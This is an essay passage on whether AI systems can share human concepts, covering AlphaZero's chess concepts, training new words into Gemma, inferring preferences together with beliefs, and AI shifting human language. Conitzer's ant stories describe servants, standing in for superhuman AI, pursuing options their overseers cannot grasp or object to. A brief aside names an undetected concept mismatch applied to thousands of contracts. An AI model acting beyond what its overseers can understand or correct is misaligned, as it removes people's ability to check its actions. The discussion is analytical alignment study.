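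In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a future AI system that is far more intelligent than people but has no first-person experience. He compares it to a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings and doesn't know what it is like to see red. He thinks it might be significantly harder for such a system to act as people would like. The difficulty would be greatest in new situations. For example, a system that had learned only how people talk about familiar injuries might approve a drug that causes pain without any of the usual signs.

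### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that human players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some of these and teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for directions that consistently separated AlphaZero's preferred line of play from worse lines from its search.

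They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero solve new positions and the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. These tests eliminated about 98 per cent of the candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

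| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. With Black's king weakened, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Players already knew the separate ideas, but the combination was new to the grandmaster. He solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four.

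Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved only because the later puzzles were easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught another AI system, it learned less from random positions than from examples of a concept, which partly rules out general improvement. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

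The study gives the proposal some support, since the grandmasters improved by seeing examples and corrections, without acquiring AlphaZero's network. But the grandmasters were deferring to AlphaZero. This was sensible because chess has an independent test, winning games, and AlphaZero plays better than any human. If an AI system had an unfamiliar concept of a fair contract, people would have no such test for deciding whether to adopt it.

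### New words for models

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts without having names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines will need new words, just as chess players needed "fork" and "pin". They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and doubt that the differences will disappear as models improve. A system that can do things nobody understands is likely to have more concepts that people lack.

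One way to teach a model a new word is to add it to the model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays the same, so a user who never types the word gets the original model.

In one experiment, Google's Gemma model was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number, whereas ten random guesses would have had a 69 per cent chance. The researchers trained a new word for varied answers, which made Gemma's guesses much more diverse. They also trained a word for answers that Gemma rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good answers.

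In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and short answers. On average, a word moved the model 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples, although the word for long answers moved it only 36 per cent. Gemma could often describe what the words meant, too. When the researchers replaced each word with a summary of Gemma's descriptions, the summaries moved the model 83 per cent of the way.

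Some of Gemma's explanations were odd. It offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" moved the model

*(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 0.65*,

or 65 per cent of the way. Gemini, another Google model, responded similarly, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

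The two models therefore shared a use of "lack" that English speakers don't have, perhaps because the same company trained both. This is awkward for the proposal. People rarely ask for a "lack" answer, so someone who had talked to Gemma for months might have assumed that it used the word as everyone else does.

So far, researchers have mostly used new words to control the length, style and tone of answers, rather than to name a machine's concept of something like a good chess plan or a fair contract. The method seems efficient. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that it worked better than a common way of fine-tuning the model on the same data. But a new word need not make anything more widely shared. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, use a word that users cannot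 type to stop them from eliciting harmful behaviour.

### Sharing a word and understanding a person

An AI system can share a concept with someone and still misunderstand them if it doesn't know how they see the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

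The observer should instead work out Alice's preference and her view of the situation together:

*P(preference, view | route) ∝ P(route | preference, view) × P(preference, view)*,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the observer starts by thinking that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. Of the four possible combinations, only one would take her to the bakery, namely that she prefers it and knows how to get there. The other three would take her to the restaurant, and in one of those she prefers the bakery. After seeing her go to the restaurant, the observer should therefore still think there is a one in three chance that she prefers the bakery. An observer who took her knowledge for granted would say that there was none.

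The researchers simulated this with mazes that contained shortcuts. In the hardest case, a person who didn't notice the shortcuts could reach her favourite goal in only one of three mazes. A program that accounted for both her preference and her view of the maze identified her favourite, while one that accounted only for preferences gave the wrong answer with high confidence. When 100 people judged the same routes, their answers were closer to those of the program that accounted for both.

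The same mistake is easy to make about money. A customer with savings in an account that pays no interest may not know that other accounts exist. An AI system managing her money could defer to bankers about what "interest" means and still conclude that she doesn't care about it. To act on her behalf, it needs to share the content of the concept and also know her conception of it. It doesn't need to hold that conception itself, just as a teacher can understand why a child thinks five coins are worth more than a note without believing it.

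### Humans who serve ants

People can correct an AI system only if they understand what it is doing. In one of Conitzer's stories about humans who serve ants, the humans have come to enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the ant colonies and kill them there. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before they are killed. The ants cannot object to the farms because they have no concept of a farm.

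Tighter limits on the humans cause a different problem. In another story, they may take only actions that the ants can recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. An antifungal drug could save the colonies, but no ant could understand it, so the humans may not make one and many colonies collapse. In a third story, a council of humans debates what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do, including whether they would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, since ants that could understand it would be very different from real ants.

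If an AI system had options as foreign to us as the farms are to ants, we could agree with it about the meaning of every word we shared and still have no words for what mattered most. Deferring to human experts would not help either, because they would not understand the options any better than we did.

People do have advantages over ants, since they have language and can learn, and the grandmasters apparently learned something from a superhuman system. Conitzer considers whether people could always follow an AI system's reasoning with enough effort and help, but sees no reason to be confident of it. People also rely on institutions they don't understand. Few savers could check how a bank manages its risks, but they can leave that to regulators, which works as long as some regulators can follow what the bank is doing.

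### Agreement about familiar cases

Even an AI system that isn't superhuman could have concepts that differ from ours without anyone noticing, just as two people can trade for years without discovering that their criteria for money differ. The survey that varied an object's original purpose, use and recognition covered eight combinations of these features. An AI system that agreed with people about banknotes, which have all three, and pebbles, which have none, could still classify the other six combinations as money or not money in 64 (2⁶) different ways.

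Defenders of the proposal can reply that people are in the same position with one another and still share the concept of money. If a new case matters, a court can decide it and everyone can adjust. This is a good reply for contracts if the correction comes in time, but an AI system that handled thousands of contracts a day could apply a strange reading to all of them before anyone challenged that reading in court. The reply doesn't work for pain, because a court's decision that something is painless doesn't stop it from hurting.

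People also have better reason to expect a person than an AI system to treat new cases as they would, because people have similar bodies and experiences. Rane and colleagues therefore think we should demand stronger proof that an AI system shares our concepts than we would demand of a person. They also note that people keep adjusting their concepts to one another as they talk, and they want AI systems to do the same.

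*Alignment Games* (2026) develops this idea. It warns that people and AI systems can use the same words for different concepts without noticing, and proposes ways for them to find and fix these differences as they work together. For example, before an AI system starts negotiating contracts, its user could ask it about unusual cases, such as whether a thumbs-up emoji counts as accepting an offer. This won't reveal every difference, but it costs much less than a court case over one.

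### When people adopt an AI system's usage

The proposal judges whether an AI system shares a concept partly by comparing its use of a word with a community's. The two uses can also come to match because the community's use shifts towards the AI's. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects evidence that people already take much of their language from AI. By one estimate, authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By another, companies used them for up to 24 per cent of the text in their press releases by late 2024. Current figures are probably higher. One study found that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech, and another found that AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more Western in style.

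Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that these findings concern who produces text and not yet what words mean. A chatbot's phrase becomes part of the language only if people keep choosing to use it. Language also changes for other reasons, so researchers have to estimate how it would have changed without AI.

A change in meaning would be especially hard to detect for institutional concepts. When Patel and colleagues asked how long it is reasonable to detain an immigrant before removal, the median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models. Suppose people began to consult chatbots about such questions, and each year their median moved a tenth of the remaining distance towards 90. After seven years the gap would shrink from 80 days to about 38. By the proposal's standard, the models would share the concept of reasonable detention much better than before, although the models themselves had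 not changed. And if what is reasonable depends partly on what the community thinks, it would be hard to show that people were mistaken.

One reply is that dictionaries, schools and courts have always influenced how people use words, and people have still shared concepts. Some changes would also be improvements, such as more people learning from chatbots that a contract can be oral. Liapis and Panagopoulos think AI output has no authority of its own, because people and institutions still decide what to adopt.

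This reply is less reassuring when people don't know they are adopting anything. Someone who disagrees with a court can read its judgment and appeal, but someone who picks up a figure from a colleague's report may have no idea it came from a chatbot. Researchers could track the problem by regularly asking people the same questions without AI help. If people's answers moved towards the models' while the models' answers stayed the same, the growing agreement would not be evidence that the models had come to share the human concept.
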